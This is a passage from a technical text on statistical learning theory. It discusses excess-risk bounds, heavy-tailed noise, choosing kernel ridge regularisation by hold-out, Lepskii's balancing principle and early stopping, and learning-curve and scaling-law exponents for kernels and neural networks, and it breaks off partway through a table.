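### Excess risk for strongly convex losses

The sampling term keeps a bound on the gap from falling faster than n^(−1/2), but the excess risk can fall faster. In 2009, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered losses that have slope at most L in the parameters and are λ-strongly convex, meaning that they remain convex when (λ/2) times the squared norm is subtracted. They used stability to prove that the average excess risk of the empirical minimiser within H is of order L²/(λn). Markov's inequality then gives a bound of order L²/(λnδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. To replace 1/δ with a logarithm, they had to assume a smooth risk and accept a worse dependence on λ. They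 asked whether a bound of order L² log(1/δ)/(λn) holds in general.

Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy came within a factor of log n in 2021. *Algorithmic Stability I* removes this factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most

1,310 L² log(e²/δ)/(λn),

whatever the dimension. The proof applies the new concentration theorem to the smallest empirical risk, viewed as a function of the sample. Replacing one example moves the minimiser by at most 4L/(λn), so the effect of one example on this minimum depends only very weakly on any other example.

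Strong convexity also holds for a convex loss plus the penalty λ‖f‖². If k(x, x) ≤ 1, both f̂ and f_λ have norm at most L/(2λ), and on that ball the penalised loss has slope at most 2L. The theorem therefore compares the penalised risks of f̂ and f_λ, and combining it with the definition of D(λ) gives

R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ D(λ) + C L² log(1/δ)/(λn).

If D(λ) falls like λ^β, the best λ gives the rate n^(−β/(1+β)). This exponent is β/(β+p) with p = 1, and obtaining it requires no knowledge of how fast the eigenvalues decay. For a target in the RKHS (β = 1) and p = 1/4, the exponent is 0.5, whereas localisation gives 0.8. The confidence term is also larger than the log(1/δ)/n term in the localised bounds, by a factor of order 1/λ. However, the proof needs no covering numbers or Bernstein condition.

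Computation is more demanding here than in Bottou and Bousquet's analysis, where an optimisation error of the same order as the sample error was enough. An optimisation error of ρ adds L√(2ρ/λ) to the bound, so ρ has to be of order L²/(λn²). Projected subgradient descent takes about n² steps to reach that error.

### Averages of heavy-tailed data

All the stability bounds assume that the loss or its slope is bounded. With squared loss and heavy-tailed noise, neither is bounded, even in the simplest regression problem, where H contains only constants. The empirical minimiser is then the sample average of the outputs, and its excess risk is its squared distance from the true mean.

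If we know only that the outputs have variance σ², Chebyshev's inequality bounds the error of the average by σ/√(nδ). Some distributions nearly reach this bound. One example is an output that equals ±σ√(n/δ) with total probability δ/n and zero otherwise, which has variance σ². With probability close to δ, the sample contains a non-zero output, and the average is then usually off by σ/√(nδ). For σ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = one in a million, this error is 10. The corresponding bound for Gaussian outputs is about 0.05.

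The median-of-means estimator avoids the problem by dividing the sample into k equal blocks, averaging each block and returning the median of the k averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, a block average is off by more than 2σ√(k/n) with probability at most 1/4. The median can be off by that much only if at least half the blocks are, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this by exp(−k/8). Choosing k = 8 log(1/δ) therefore gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error of at most

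5.7σ√(log(1/δ)/n).

In the example, 111 blocks reduce the bound from 10 to 0.21. But at δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.10 that Chebyshev's inequality guarantees for the plain average. The number of blocks also depends on δ, so a different confidence level requires a different estimator.

The same device greatly improves the dependence on δ for a learning algorithm whose guarantee holds only on average. We fit a function on each of k blocks of the data. For each fit, we find the radius of the smallest ball centred on it that contains more than half of all the fits, and we return the fit with the smallest radius. If more than half of the fits lie within r of f* in L2, this radius is at most 2r and the ball contains one of those fits, so the returned function is within 3r of f*. For an average excess risk of A n^(−1/2) and δ = 10^(−6), the resulting bound is about 380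 times A n^(−1/2), compared with a million times from Markov's inequality. The method requires distances between functions, which we can estimate from unlabelled inputs.

### Why a few more moments are enough

With more than two moments, even the plain average behaves much better. Suppose that the average of |y|^m is at most B for some m > 2. The sum of n outputs can be large because many outputs are slightly too large or because a single one is huge. The first case contributes an error of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n), as for Gaussian outputs. For the second, the probability that some output exceeds nt in absolute value is at most nB/(nt)^m. Setting this equal to δ gives

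t = B^(1/m) δ^(−1/m) n^(−(1−1/m)).

By the Fuk–Nagaev inequality, the error is at most the sum of these two terms, up to constants. The second term grows faster than the Gaussian term as δ shrinks, but it also falls faster as n grows. For m = 4, B = σ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 0.003 and the Gaussian term is 0.021. At δ = 10⁻⁶ they are close, at 0.032 and 0.037 respectively.

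Kernel ridge regression is also linear in the outputs, so a version of this inequality for Hilbert spaces applies to it. Wang reports that Mollenhauer and colleagues used this version to prove the optimal rate n^(−β/(β+p)) under heavy-tailed noise for targets in the RKHS. Earlier results for least squares under noise with few finite moments, such as those of Han and Wellner, give slower rates that depend on m.

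### Random features with heavy-tailed noise

Wang extends the result to targets outside the RKHS and to random features. The random-feature method writes the kernel as an average of products ψ(x, w)ψ(x′, w) over a random parameter w, and approximates it by the average over K random draws of w. Training then takes time of order nK² instead of n³. The functions ψ must be bounded, and the noise must have mean zero, bounded variance and a bounded m-th absolute moment at every input, for some integer m ≥ 3. The result also assumes the usual source, capacity and embedding conditions, with β + p > α and β ≤ 2.

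Under these assumptions, the excess risk is at most a constant times log²(c/δ) n^(−β/(β+p)) with probability at least 1 − δ, as for light-tailed noise. Neither λ = n^(−1/(β+p)) nor the required K depends on m. The price is a larger minimum sample size. Besides exceeding some n₀, n must be at least of order

δ^(−2(β+p)/((m−2)(β+2p−α))).

For α close to p, the required number of examples scales roughly as δ^(−2/(m−2)). Ignoring constants, δ = 0.01 requires 10,000 examples for m = 3 and 100 for m = 4. For δ = 10⁻⁶, these numbers become 10¹² and 10⁶.

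The bound also depends on δ through the condition n ≥ n₀, even when the noise is Gaussian. Wang uses Chebyshev's inequality to bound how much the approximation error fluctuates over the training inputs, which leaves a 1/(nδ) term in the excess risk. To make this term small enough, n must be of order δ^(−(β+p)/(β+p−α)), up to logarithms. With β = 1 and p = α = 1/4, that is about 32 million at δ = one in a million. In this case, noise with four moments does not increase the required sample size.

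The number of features, K, can be a more serious limitation. For β < 1, K must be of order n^(1/(β+p)), up to logarithms, which is more than n when β + p < 1. Features that suit the input distribution reduce the required number to order n^(p/(β+p)). For n = 10,000, β = 0.8 and p = 1/4, the two formulas give about 6,400 and 9 features, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Wang's simulations used a periodic Sobolev kernel with p = 1/4, features of the economical kind and sample sizes from 128 to 4,096. The noise followed a Gaussian distribution, a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, or a centred Pareto distribution with tail index 5, each with variance 1. The table gives the exponents fitted to the average error over 100 runs at the five largest sample sizes.

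| β | Predicted | Gaussian | Student's t | Pareto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Heavy tails do not visibly slow the rate. However, the experiment does not test the dependence on δ, because averages over 100 runs contain little information about rare samples.

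Wang also compared ordinary least squares with robust alternatives at n = 2,048 and β = 0.8, using 512 features for each. Under heavy-tailed noise, the Huber loss had the lowest error, especially when the noise was strong. Least squares came close and usually beat both output truncation and a median-of-means version with three, five or nine blocks. Median regression did badly under Pareto noise because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean, and more data does not remove that difference.

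## Choosing the regularisation without knowing the smoothness

The best rate for kernel ridge regression requires λ = n^(−1/(β+p)). The capacity exponent p depends only on the kernel and the inputs, so we can estimate it from the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. The source exponent β depends on the unknown target f*. If we guess b instead of β, the squared bias is of order n^(−β/(b+p)) and the variance is of order n^(−b/(b+p)). With p = 1/4 and β = 1/2, the right λ gives the rate n^(−0.67), while guessing b = 1 gives n^(−0.40) and guessing b = 1/4 gives n^(−0.50).

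### Hold-out selection

The most common remedy is to try many values of λ and compare them on data that the fits have not used.

1. Split the sample into a training part and a validation part of n′ pairs.
2. On the training part, fit a predictor for each of G values of λ, usually a geometric grid such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on.
3. Clip all predictions at ±M, where M bounds the outputs.
4. Keep the predictor with the smallest average squared error on the validation part.

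Once we fix the training part, the G clipped predictors are fixed functions, so step 4 is empirical risk minimisation over a finite class. Let r be the excess risk of one candidate. As before, clipping limits the variance of its excess loss to 16M²r. Bernstein's inequality and a union bound then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the validation estimate of r is off by at most r/3 + c for every candidate, where c is a constant times M² log(2G/δ)/n′. (This estimate involves the unknown loss of f*, but that loss is the same for all candidates and does not affect their order.) The selected predictor has the lowest estimate, so

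(2/3) r_selected − c ≤ (4/3) r_best + c,

and hence r_selected ≤ 2 r_best + 3c.

Huang, Labarrière and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Hyper-Kernel Ridge Regression*, prove a version with explicit constants. Their bound is twice the error bound for a suitable grid value, plus 52M² log(2G/δ)/n′. With M = 1/2, n′ = 5,000, G = 100 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.022. Raising G to 10,000 increases it to 0.034. This term decreases as 1/n′, so the bound keeps the optimal exponent if n′ is a fixed fraction of n. Training on half the data multiplies the main bound by at most 2, and a grid with ratio Q between neighbours multiplies λ^β by at most Q^β.

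The same argument applies when hold-out selects more than λ. Huang and colleagues' method projects the inputs onto a few directions before applying ridge regression, and hold-out chooses both λ and the number of directions. With 50 inputs and 20 values of λ, there are 1,000 candidates. In their simulations the target depended on three directions, but with larger samples a model with 20 directions consistently predicted better, so the choice that predicts best need not reveal the true structure.

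*Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube* (2026) proves a similar inequality for the average error without requiring bounded outputs, under noise with Gaussian-like tails. The variance bound matters much more, because without it the error added by selection would be of order √(log(G/δ)/n′). The hold-out guarantee in *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (2026) has this weaker form, so preserving an error of ε takes more than ε^(−2) log(G/δ) validation examples. For ε = 0.001, that is more than 10^6 log(G/δ) examples, compared with 10^3 log(G/δ), up to constants, under the variance bound.

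Classification under the margin condition with exponent κ lies between these cases. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) shows that selection adds an error of order (log(2G/δ)/n′)^((1+κ)/(2+κ)). This error shrinks more slowly than 1/n′, but has the same exponent as the best rate for a class of finite VC dimension.

### The balancing principle

Hold-out works because validation errors estimate the risk, but they do not estimate the distance from f̂ to f* in the RKHS norm, which matters when the aim is to reconstruct a hidden cause from its observed effects. Blanchard, Mathé and Mücke (2019), in *Lepskii Principle in Supervised Learning*, point out that a λ good for prediction may be bad for reconstruction. They instead use the balancing principle, which needs no validation set. Oleg Lepskii introduced it around 1990 for signals in Gaussian noise.

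Let f̂_λ be the fit at λ, and suppose that

‖f̂_λ − f*‖₂ ≤ b(λ) + v(λ).

The bias bound b(λ) is unknown and grows with λ. The noise bound v(λ), roughly σ√(N(λ)/n), shrinks as λ grows, and we can compute it if we know σ. The rule selects the largest λ in the grid for which

‖f̂_λ − f̂_λ′‖₂ ≤ 4v(λ′) for every smaller λ′ in the grid.

For the proof, let λ* be the largest grid value with b(λ*) ≤ v(λ*). For any smaller λ′, f̂_λ* and f̂_λ′ are both within 2v(λ′) of f*, so they differ by at most 4v(λ′) and λ* passes the test. The selected value is therefore at least λ*. Its fit is within 4v(λ*) of f̂_λ*, because it also passed the comparison with λ*. The rule thus selects a fit within 6v(λ*) of f* without estimating β.

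In the earlier example, the kernel is min(x, x′), f* = 1, σ² = 0.25 and n = 10,000. With a grid of powers of ten, the fits at λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001 differ by about 0.19. This exceeds the test's threshold of 0.14, so the rule rejects 0.01. It typically accepts 0.001, which gives an excess risk of about 0.016, whereas the best λ would give 0.005. The rule tends to oversmooth because it counts a difference as bias only if the difference is clearly larger than the noise.

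The user must supply upper bounds on the size of the noise instead of a validation set. Blanchard and colleagues estimate the effective dimension N(λ) from the kernel matrix. They measure the difference between two fits by its mean square at the training inputs plus λ′ times its squared RKHS norm, so one choice of λ works for both prediction and reconstruction. For targets in the RKHS, the excess risk is of order n^(−β/(β+p)) (log log n)⁶ if the method does not saturate. The log log n factor comes from a union bound over a grid of only about log n values, as *Adaptivity for Regularized Kernel Methods by Lepskii's Principle* (2018) also shows.

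These factors are not negligible, since (log log n)⁶ is about 330 at n = one million. The rule also excludes very small λ. With δ = 0.05 and a grid that halves λ at each step, it admits no value of λ until n reaches about 24,000. In practice, users would have to replace the theoretical constants with much smaller ones.

### Early stopping

Early stopping drops the penalty and limits the number of gradient steps instead. For squared loss, start from f = 0 and take T gradient steps of size η on half the empirical risk. Along an eigenvector of Lₙ with eigenvalue μ, each step removes a fraction ημ of the remaining distance to the least-squares solution. After T steps, the remaining fraction is

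(1 − ημ)^T, or about e^(−ηTμ).

This is the fraction lost under gradient flow with 1/λ = ηT. For η = 0.5 and T = 200, ηT = 100, so λ = 0.01. A direction with μ = 0.001 then loses 90% of its coefficient, about as much as under ridge regression. Stopping when ηT is about n^(1/(β+p)) gives the rate n^(−β/(β+p)) without saturation. With β = 1, p = 1/4, n = 10,000 and η = 1, this means stopping after about 1,600 steps.

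A similar relation holds for any smooth convex loss. Schölpple, Liu and Steinwart (2026), in *Self-Regularized Learning Methods*, show that if the steps are small enough and their sizes add up to t, then the iterate f_t satisfies

Rₙ(f_t) ≤ Rₙ(g) + ‖g‖²/(2t) for every g in H.

The right-hand side is the penalised empirical risk of g with λ = 1/(2t). For non-smooth losses of bounded slope, Lin and colleagues use step sizes proportional to t^(−θ) with θ > 1/2. Without a Bernstein condition, their best stopping time T satisfies T^(1−θ) of order n^(1/(1+2β)) and gives the rate n^(−β/(1+2β)), up to a factor of log(2/δ). The step sizes add up to about T^(1−θ), so their best total is of the same order in n for every such θ.

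All these stopping times again depend on β. Hold-out takes especially little computation here, because a single run produces all the candidates. Many practitioners stop once the validation error has not improved for a set number of checks, known as the patience. *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* notes that the hold-out guarantee then covers only the candidates the run has reached, and the error might have fallen again if the run had continued. The balancing principle gives a stopping rule that needs no validation data, since Blanchard and colleagues' theorem includes gradient descent.

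### A stopping rule for random features

The balancing principle compares every pair of candidates. In August 2026, Wang, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Regularization for Random Features*, proposed a rule for random-feature ridge regression that compares only neighbours. Its candidates are λ_k = 1/(hk) for k = 1, 2, …, which are equally spaced in 1/λ, like gradient steps of equal size. The scan starts at the smallest λ and moves upwards. It stops when the difference between two neighbouring fits first exceeds

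Cλ√(N(λ)/n),

apart from logarithmic factors, and keeps the fit with the smaller λ of the two.

Neighbouring fits differ by at most a constant times hλ[√(N(λ)/n) + λ^(β/2)]. The first term in the bracket is noise and the second is bias. Two cases cover all outcomes:

- If the scan stops below the best λ, the large difference shows that the noise is at most of the same order as λ^(β/2). Both are then small enough for the optimal rate.
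- If it passes the best λ, all differences from there on were below the threshold. They add up to no more than the order of the noise at the best λ, so the fit is still close to the best one.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most a constant times

n^(−β/(β+p)) log⁸(80K/δ),

where K is the largest number of candidates that the rule allows. The theorem requires β + p > 1, β ≤ 2 and a grid that covers the best λ. With K = 50 and δ = 0.05, the logarithmic factor is about 260 million, so only the exponent is informative.

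The user must still choose the number of random features and the threshold constant. The minimum number of features needed depends on the unknown exponents. A number that is sufficient for all exponents is of order 1/λ² at the smallest λ, or a million features for λ = 0.001, ignoring constants and a logarithm. Wang and colleagues used 100 features in most simulations. Their threshold constant ranged from 0.0005 to 0.08 across experiments, and they leave open how to set it from the data.

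With these settings, the rule predicted about as well as the all-pairs rule and cross-validation, which repeats hold-out with different validation parts. It may not make fewer comparisons than the all-pairs rule, however, because an equally spaced grid needs many more values. Going from λ = 0.02 to 0.00001 takes 2,000 values with h = 50, but only 12 values, and 66 pairs, if λ halves each time. The new rule was still usually faster in timings on six real data sets, even with up to 1,000 candidates against 11.

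### Algorithms that control their own norm

Proofs for early stopping used to follow each algorithm step by step. Schölpple and colleagues replace this with one property. They call a method self-regularised if, at every stopping time t,

‖f̂_t‖ ≤ C‖f‖ for every f in H with the same empirical risk as f̂_t.

The full definition also allows an additive constant and requires the empirical risk to change continuously with t, from a value at least as high as the zero function's risk down to the lowest value in H. Penalised minimisation has this property with C = 1.

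Gradient descent has this property with C = 2, for smooth convex losses and small enough steps. If f has the same empirical risk as the final iterate, then every earlier iterate has at least as large an empirical risk as f, so no step increases the distance to f. Gradient descent starts at zero, so the final distance to f is at most ‖f‖, and the triangle inequality gives ‖f̂_t‖ ≤ 2‖f‖. The paper also proves the property for mirror descent, which measures distances differently, and for the proximal point algorithm, which solves a small penalised problem at each step.

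A rate follows from comparing f̂_t with the penalised solution at the best λ. The empirical risk of f̂_t changes continuously with t, and at some t it equals that of the penalised solution. At that t, the norm of f̂_t is at most C times that of the penalised solution, so f̂_t nearly minimises the penalised objective and the analysis of clipped predictions applies. For squared loss, this gives the rate n^(−β/(β+p)) for β ≤ 1 with high probability, under the same kind of condition on peaks that Steinwart, Hush and Scovel needed. For smooth losses of bounded slope without a Bernstein condition, the exponent at β = 1 is 1/2, whereas Lin and colleagues obtained 1/3.

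The theorem guarantees a good stopping time for each data set, but finding it this way would require knowing the best λ and the penalised solution. In practice, one would combine the method with hold-out.

### Why confidence intervals cannot adapt in the same way

These methods attain nearly the best rate for each β without the user knowing β. In general, however, no confidence set adapts in the same way. Such a set would be a ball around f̂ that contains f* with probability 1 − δ for every f* in a large class, and whose radius shrinks faster when f* is smoother.

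Suppose that d = 1, the noise has variance 1 and f* has smoothness of at least 1. If f* has smoothness 2, an adaptive band for the whole function should have a half-width of about n^(−2/5), or 0.004 at n = 1,000,000. Now add to f* a single bump of height 0.01 and width 0.01, which is compatible with smoothness 1. About 10,000 inputs fall under the bump, and the average noise there has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the data cannot reliably reveal it. A band of half-width 0.004 would therefore often fail to contain the function with the bump. According to *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024), this kind of adaptation is impossible when the error is measured by its largest value over all points, even with only two possible smoothness levels.

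In the L2 norm, one narrow bump adds little to the distance between two functions, and some adaptation is possible. *Adaptive confidence sets in L^2* (2011) shows that if the smoothness is at least s₀, the radius can adapt to smoothness levels up to 2s₀. The limit is 2s₀ because tests can detect rough deviations only if their L2 size is above about n^(−2s₀/(4s₀+1)), and the adaptive radius n^(−s/(2s+1)) is at least that large exactly when s ≤ 2s₀. With s₀ = 1 and n = one million, tests cannot detect rough deviations below about 0.004. The radius for s = 2 is also 0.004, but for s = 4 it would have to be 0.002.

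*Adaptive confidence balls* also finds that confidence balls can adapt only over a limited range of smoothness classes, a limit that does not apply to estimators. Carpentier (2013), in *Honest and adaptive confidence sets in Lp*, traces how the scope for adaptation changes as the measure of error moves from the L2 norm to the largest error. To adapt over a wider range, we have to assume that the true function is either smooth or well separated from the smooth functions, and we cannot check this assumption from the data.

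After an adaptive fit, we do not know which a and C apply in a bound of the form C log(2/δ) n^(−a), and we cannot reliably infer them from the selected λ. This limits how we can use such a bound on a single data set.

A fresh test set gives a numerical guarantee for the risk, but not for the excess risk. With 5,000 test pairs and losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of ±0.019 around the test error, however smooth f* is. If the test error is 0.26, the excess risk could be about 0.01 with a noise variance of 0.25, or about 0.06 with one of 0.20. Separating the excess risk from the noise variance requires further information, such as repeated measurements at the same input.

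## Predicted exponents and measured learning curves

To measure a learning rate, we train the same method on samples of increasing size, estimate the excess risk of each fit on fresh data and plot the results on logarithmic axes. If the excess risk falls like n^(−a), the points lie on a line with slope −a. The measured exponent may differ from the minimax exponent because a learning curve is measured on one fixed target.

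### Kernel regression on images

Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, measured learning curves on two standard image collections. They labelled the handwritten digits in MNIST 1 or −1 according to parity, and merged the ten classes of small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. They ran kernel regression without a penalty, averaged over 400 runs and fitted a line over the last tenfold increase in n. The exponent was about 0.4 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, with either a Gaussian or a Laplace kernel. Support vector classification gave nearly the same exponents.

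Their prediction rests on the idea that n examples determine roughly the first n coefficients aᵢ of f* in the kernel's eigenfunctions, so the error is about the sum of aᵢ² over i > n. To estimate the coefficients, they computed the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix on a large sample and took the inner product of each with the vector of labels. The squared coefficients fell like i^(−1.36) for MNIST and i^(−1.07) for CIFAR-10, which predicts learning exponents of 0.36 and 0.07.

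Spigler and colleagues call this good agreement, which is true for MNIST. With the measured exponent, halving the error takes 5.7 times as much data; with the predicted exponent, it takes 6.9 times as much. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding factors are about 1,000 and 20,000, so a difference of 0.03 between small exponents greatly affects extrapolation.

### Why noise-free curves can fall faster

There is hardly any noise in these labels, since it is rarely in doubt whether a digit is odd. This changes the best possible rate. In the earlier lower bound, each cell of width h contained a bump of height h^s, and noise hid the bump's direction unless the cell held many examples. Without noise, one example near the middle of the bump reveals its direction. Bumps can then hide only in cells that contain almost no data, which have a width of about n^(−1/d), and the squared error is of order

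n^(−2s/d).

In terms of the kernel, this exponent is β/p instead of β/(β + p). With s = 2 and d = 4, it is 1 instead of 0.5. Stone's lower bound still holds, because it concerns a class that includes noisy distributions.

If d is 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, an exponent of 0.4 would require a target with 157 derivatives. Spigler and colleagues therefore measured how quickly the distance from an image to its nearest neighbour shrinks as n grows. This distance falls like n^(−1/d), where d is now an effective dimension of about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. With these dimensions, the implied smoothness is 3 for MNIST and 1.75 for CIFAR-10.

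Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, worked out how one regime gives way to the other. They model the kernel's features as Gaussian variables and assume exact power laws for the eigenvalues and coefficients. Without a penalty, and for β up to 2, the excess risk is of order

n^(−β/p) + σ².

The curve first falls at the noise-free rate and then flattens at around n = σ^(−2p/β). With the best λ at each n, it keeps falling but more slowly, with exponent β/(β + p). The derivation is not fully rigorous, but its predictions closely match the simulations.

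For real data, they also estimated β and p from the kernel matrix and the labels, without using the learning curves. In the notation used here, their estimates give the following exponents.

| Data and kernel | p | β | Noise-free exponent | Noisy exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST, polynomial | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| MNIST, polynomial | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, Gaussian | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
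| Superconductivity, Gaussian | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The Fashion-MNIST task is to distinguish T-shirts from coats, and the superconductivity task is to predict a material's critical temperature from 81 attributes. Every β is far below 1, so the misspecified case is the usual one for these data.

Cui and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the labels and chose λ by cross-validation. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 or 1, the MNIST curves followed the noisy exponent. The Fashion-MNIST curves showed only the noise-free exponent, and on the superconductivity data the two predicted exponents were too close to tell apart. With λ = 0, a single Fashion-MNIST curve showed both regimes. For the polynomial kernel on MNIST, noise of standard deviation 0.1 should start to matter only at about 360,000 examples (ignoring constants), five times the size of the data set. A measured exponent above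 the minimax rate may therefore mean only that the sample is still too small for the noise to matter.

These estimates are not very precise, because real eigenvalues follow a power law only roughly and the fitted β and p depend on the fitting range. For MNIST with a Gaussian kernel, Cui and colleagues' values imply an exponent of 0.32, whereas Spigler and colleagues predicted 0.36 and measured 0.4.

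More recent work predicts the whole curve, including its constants. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, start from the variances of the data along its principal directions. For kernels that treat all directions alike, they approximate the eigenfunctions by products of polynomials in these directions. Each eigenvalue is the product of the corresponding variances times a factor that depends only on the degree. For example, if two directions have variances 0.5 and 0.1, the product of their coordinates has eigenvalue 0.05 times the factor for degree 2. They then use an existing formula to compute the average test error from the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients.

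The approximation can be proved only for Gaussian data in certain limits, but its predictions were accurate on CIFAR-5m, Street View House Numbers and ImageNet. The formula estimates the average error for one particular target, so its accuracy does not tighten worst-case bounds, which must hold for a whole class of targets.

### Neural networks and the dimension of the data

For neural networks, researchers usually fit the test loss with a curve L∞ + Cn^(−a), where L∞ corresponds to the noise variance. The fitted exponent a is sensitive to L∞. If the excess loss is 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 at n, 10n and 100n, then a = 0.30. Setting L∞ too high by 0.05 raises the fitted exponent to 0.42.

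Hestness and colleagues reported learning-curve exponents in 2017. Spigler and colleagues quote values of about 0.3 for speech recognition, 0.3 to 0.5 for image classification and 0.06 to 0.09 for language modelling, and say that no theory explained them.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that the loss falls as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters and d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, gave a similar argument for the sample size n. A new input is about n^(−1/d) from the nearest training input. A network that is roughly linear between training points has an error of order the square of this distance, n^(−2/d), so its squared-error loss is of order n^(−4/d). This is the noise-free rate n^(−2s/d) with s = 2.

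Bahri and colleagues also give a kernel version. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall like i^(−1−a) and the target is a random combination of its features, the loss falls like n^(−a). A kernel with t continuous derivatives on a d-dimensional set has eigenvalues of order i^(−1−t/d) or smaller, so d limits the exponent here as well.

Bahri and colleagues trained one network on labels generated by another, which let them set d, and the measured exponents closely followed 4/d. They describe the relation as "less clear" on standard image data. Merging the classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer groups did not change the exponent, but adding noise to the input images had a strong effect, which suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels. For small networks with far more examples than parameters, theory predicts an exponent of 1 whatever the data, and the measured exponents were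 consistent with this.

*Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) applies the dimension formula to networks that approximate particle-physics calculations, where the number of degrees of freedom gives d exactly. It treats the formula as a lower bound on the exponent, since networks can exploit more structure than the argument assumes. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) fits an exponent of 0.54 and infers a low dimension from it, about 7 if the numerator is 4. This inference does not test the formula, because any exponent would yield some dimension.

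### Language models

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) points out that text has no obvious smooth surface, so newer theories for language models start from other properties of the data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two measurements. The correlation between tokens (words or parts of words) that are m positions apart falls like m^(−b). The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous m tokens, approaches a limit as m grows, and the gap to that limit shrinks like m^(−g).

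A corpus of n tokens determines correlations only to within about n^(−1/2). It therefore reveals dependence up to the distance at which m^(−b) equals n^(−1/2), or m = n^(1/(2b)). If the model makes good use of a context of this length, its excess loss is of order m^(−g), which gives

a = g/(2b).

For TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, g = 0.325 and b = 0.88, so a = 0.185. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, g = 0.265 and b = 0.94, so a = 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch, and the measured curves were consistent with these values. The confidence intervals overlapped the predicted range for fits to as many as 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories and for a fit to all eight points on WikiText.

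This is the most direct test so far for language, but it has two limitations. First, g comes from the losses of trained models, because direct counts are infeasible for long contexts, so the prediction is not entirely independent of the measurement, although other architectures gave consistent values. Second, the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, far less than in commercial models.

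In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue instead that the data exponent is 1/3 whatever the text. They attribute it to the softmax function, which turns a model's outputs into probabilities. When the correct distribution is sharply peaked, the gradients shrink in a way that makes the loss fall as training time to the power −1/3. Training time is roughly proportional to n in a single pass through the data. Liu and Gore point out that 1/3 is close to both the original exponent for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, 0.28, and the 0.37 from a later refit of reconstructed data. In most of their own fits, they set the exponent in advance, so the results show that 1/3 is compatible with the data but not that other values fit worse.

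The two theories may describe different situations. Cagnetta and colleagues try to make the data the only limit, while Liu and Gore argue that large training runs are limited by the number of steps. The exponents predicted for the two text collections differ by only about one and a half standard errors, so these collections alone aren't enough to tell whether the exponent depends on the data.

In the simpler setting of *Effective Frontiers* (2026), the predicted exponents are close to the measured ones. Suppose the i-th most common pattern has frequency i^(−u). A sample of size n typically contains the patterns with frequency above 1/n, and the others have a total frequency of order n^(−(u−1)/u). For u = 1.3, 1.7 and 2.1, the predicted exponents (u−1)/u are 0.23, 0.41 and 0.52, and the measured ones are 0.24, 0.43 and 0.55.

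### How loose the constants are

The exponents are often roughly right, but the bounds themselves can be useless. Linear regression on the superconductivity data should be a favourable case, with 82 coefficients and 21,263 materials. Scale the outputs and predictions to lie between 0 and 1, so that M = R = 1. At δ = 0.05, Theorem C* then bounds the sample error by the ε that solves

ε = (288/21,263) × [82 log(96/ε) + log 20].

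The bound on the sample error is about 3.7, although that error cannot exceed 1. The usual estimate for least squares, the residual variance times the number of coefficients divided by n, is at most about 0.001. The bound is therefore too large by a factor of nearly 4,000, and it would guarantee a sample error of 0.001 only with about 270 million materials.

The bound is looser for a neural network. A fully connected network with five layers of weights and width 1,024 has about four million weights for MNIST images. If each weight takes 32 bits, the union bound over all such networks gives a deviation of about 27 for 60,000 training images. Even with one bit per weight, the deviation would be 4.8. Networks of this kind typically misclassify around 2% of test images, and Hoeffding's inequality for the 10,000 test images adds only 0.012 to the measured error at 95% confidence. Nearly all the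 looseness therefore comes from requiring the bound to hold for every function the network could have learned.

Bounds based on the size of the trained weights are meant to avoid this problem. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, evaluated several such bounds for networks of this size on MNIST. They trained with one example per gradient step until 99% of the training images were classified correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least like n^(0.68), because the distance of the weights from their starting point and the product of the layers' norms both increased with n. At these rates, ten times the data reduces the error by a factor of 2.7 and increases the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

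### Fitting noisy data exactly

Large networks often fit every training label, wrong ones included, and still predict well. Least squares shows how this can happen. Let the inputs have k independent Gaussian coordinates of equal variance. If k > n, many linear functions fit the data exactly, and we choose the one with the smallest norm. The noise then adds an average of σ²k/(n − k − 1) to the excess risk when k < n − 1, and σ²n/(k − n − 1) when k > n + 1. For n = 1,000:

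| Number of parameters k | Contribution of the noise |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.11σ² |
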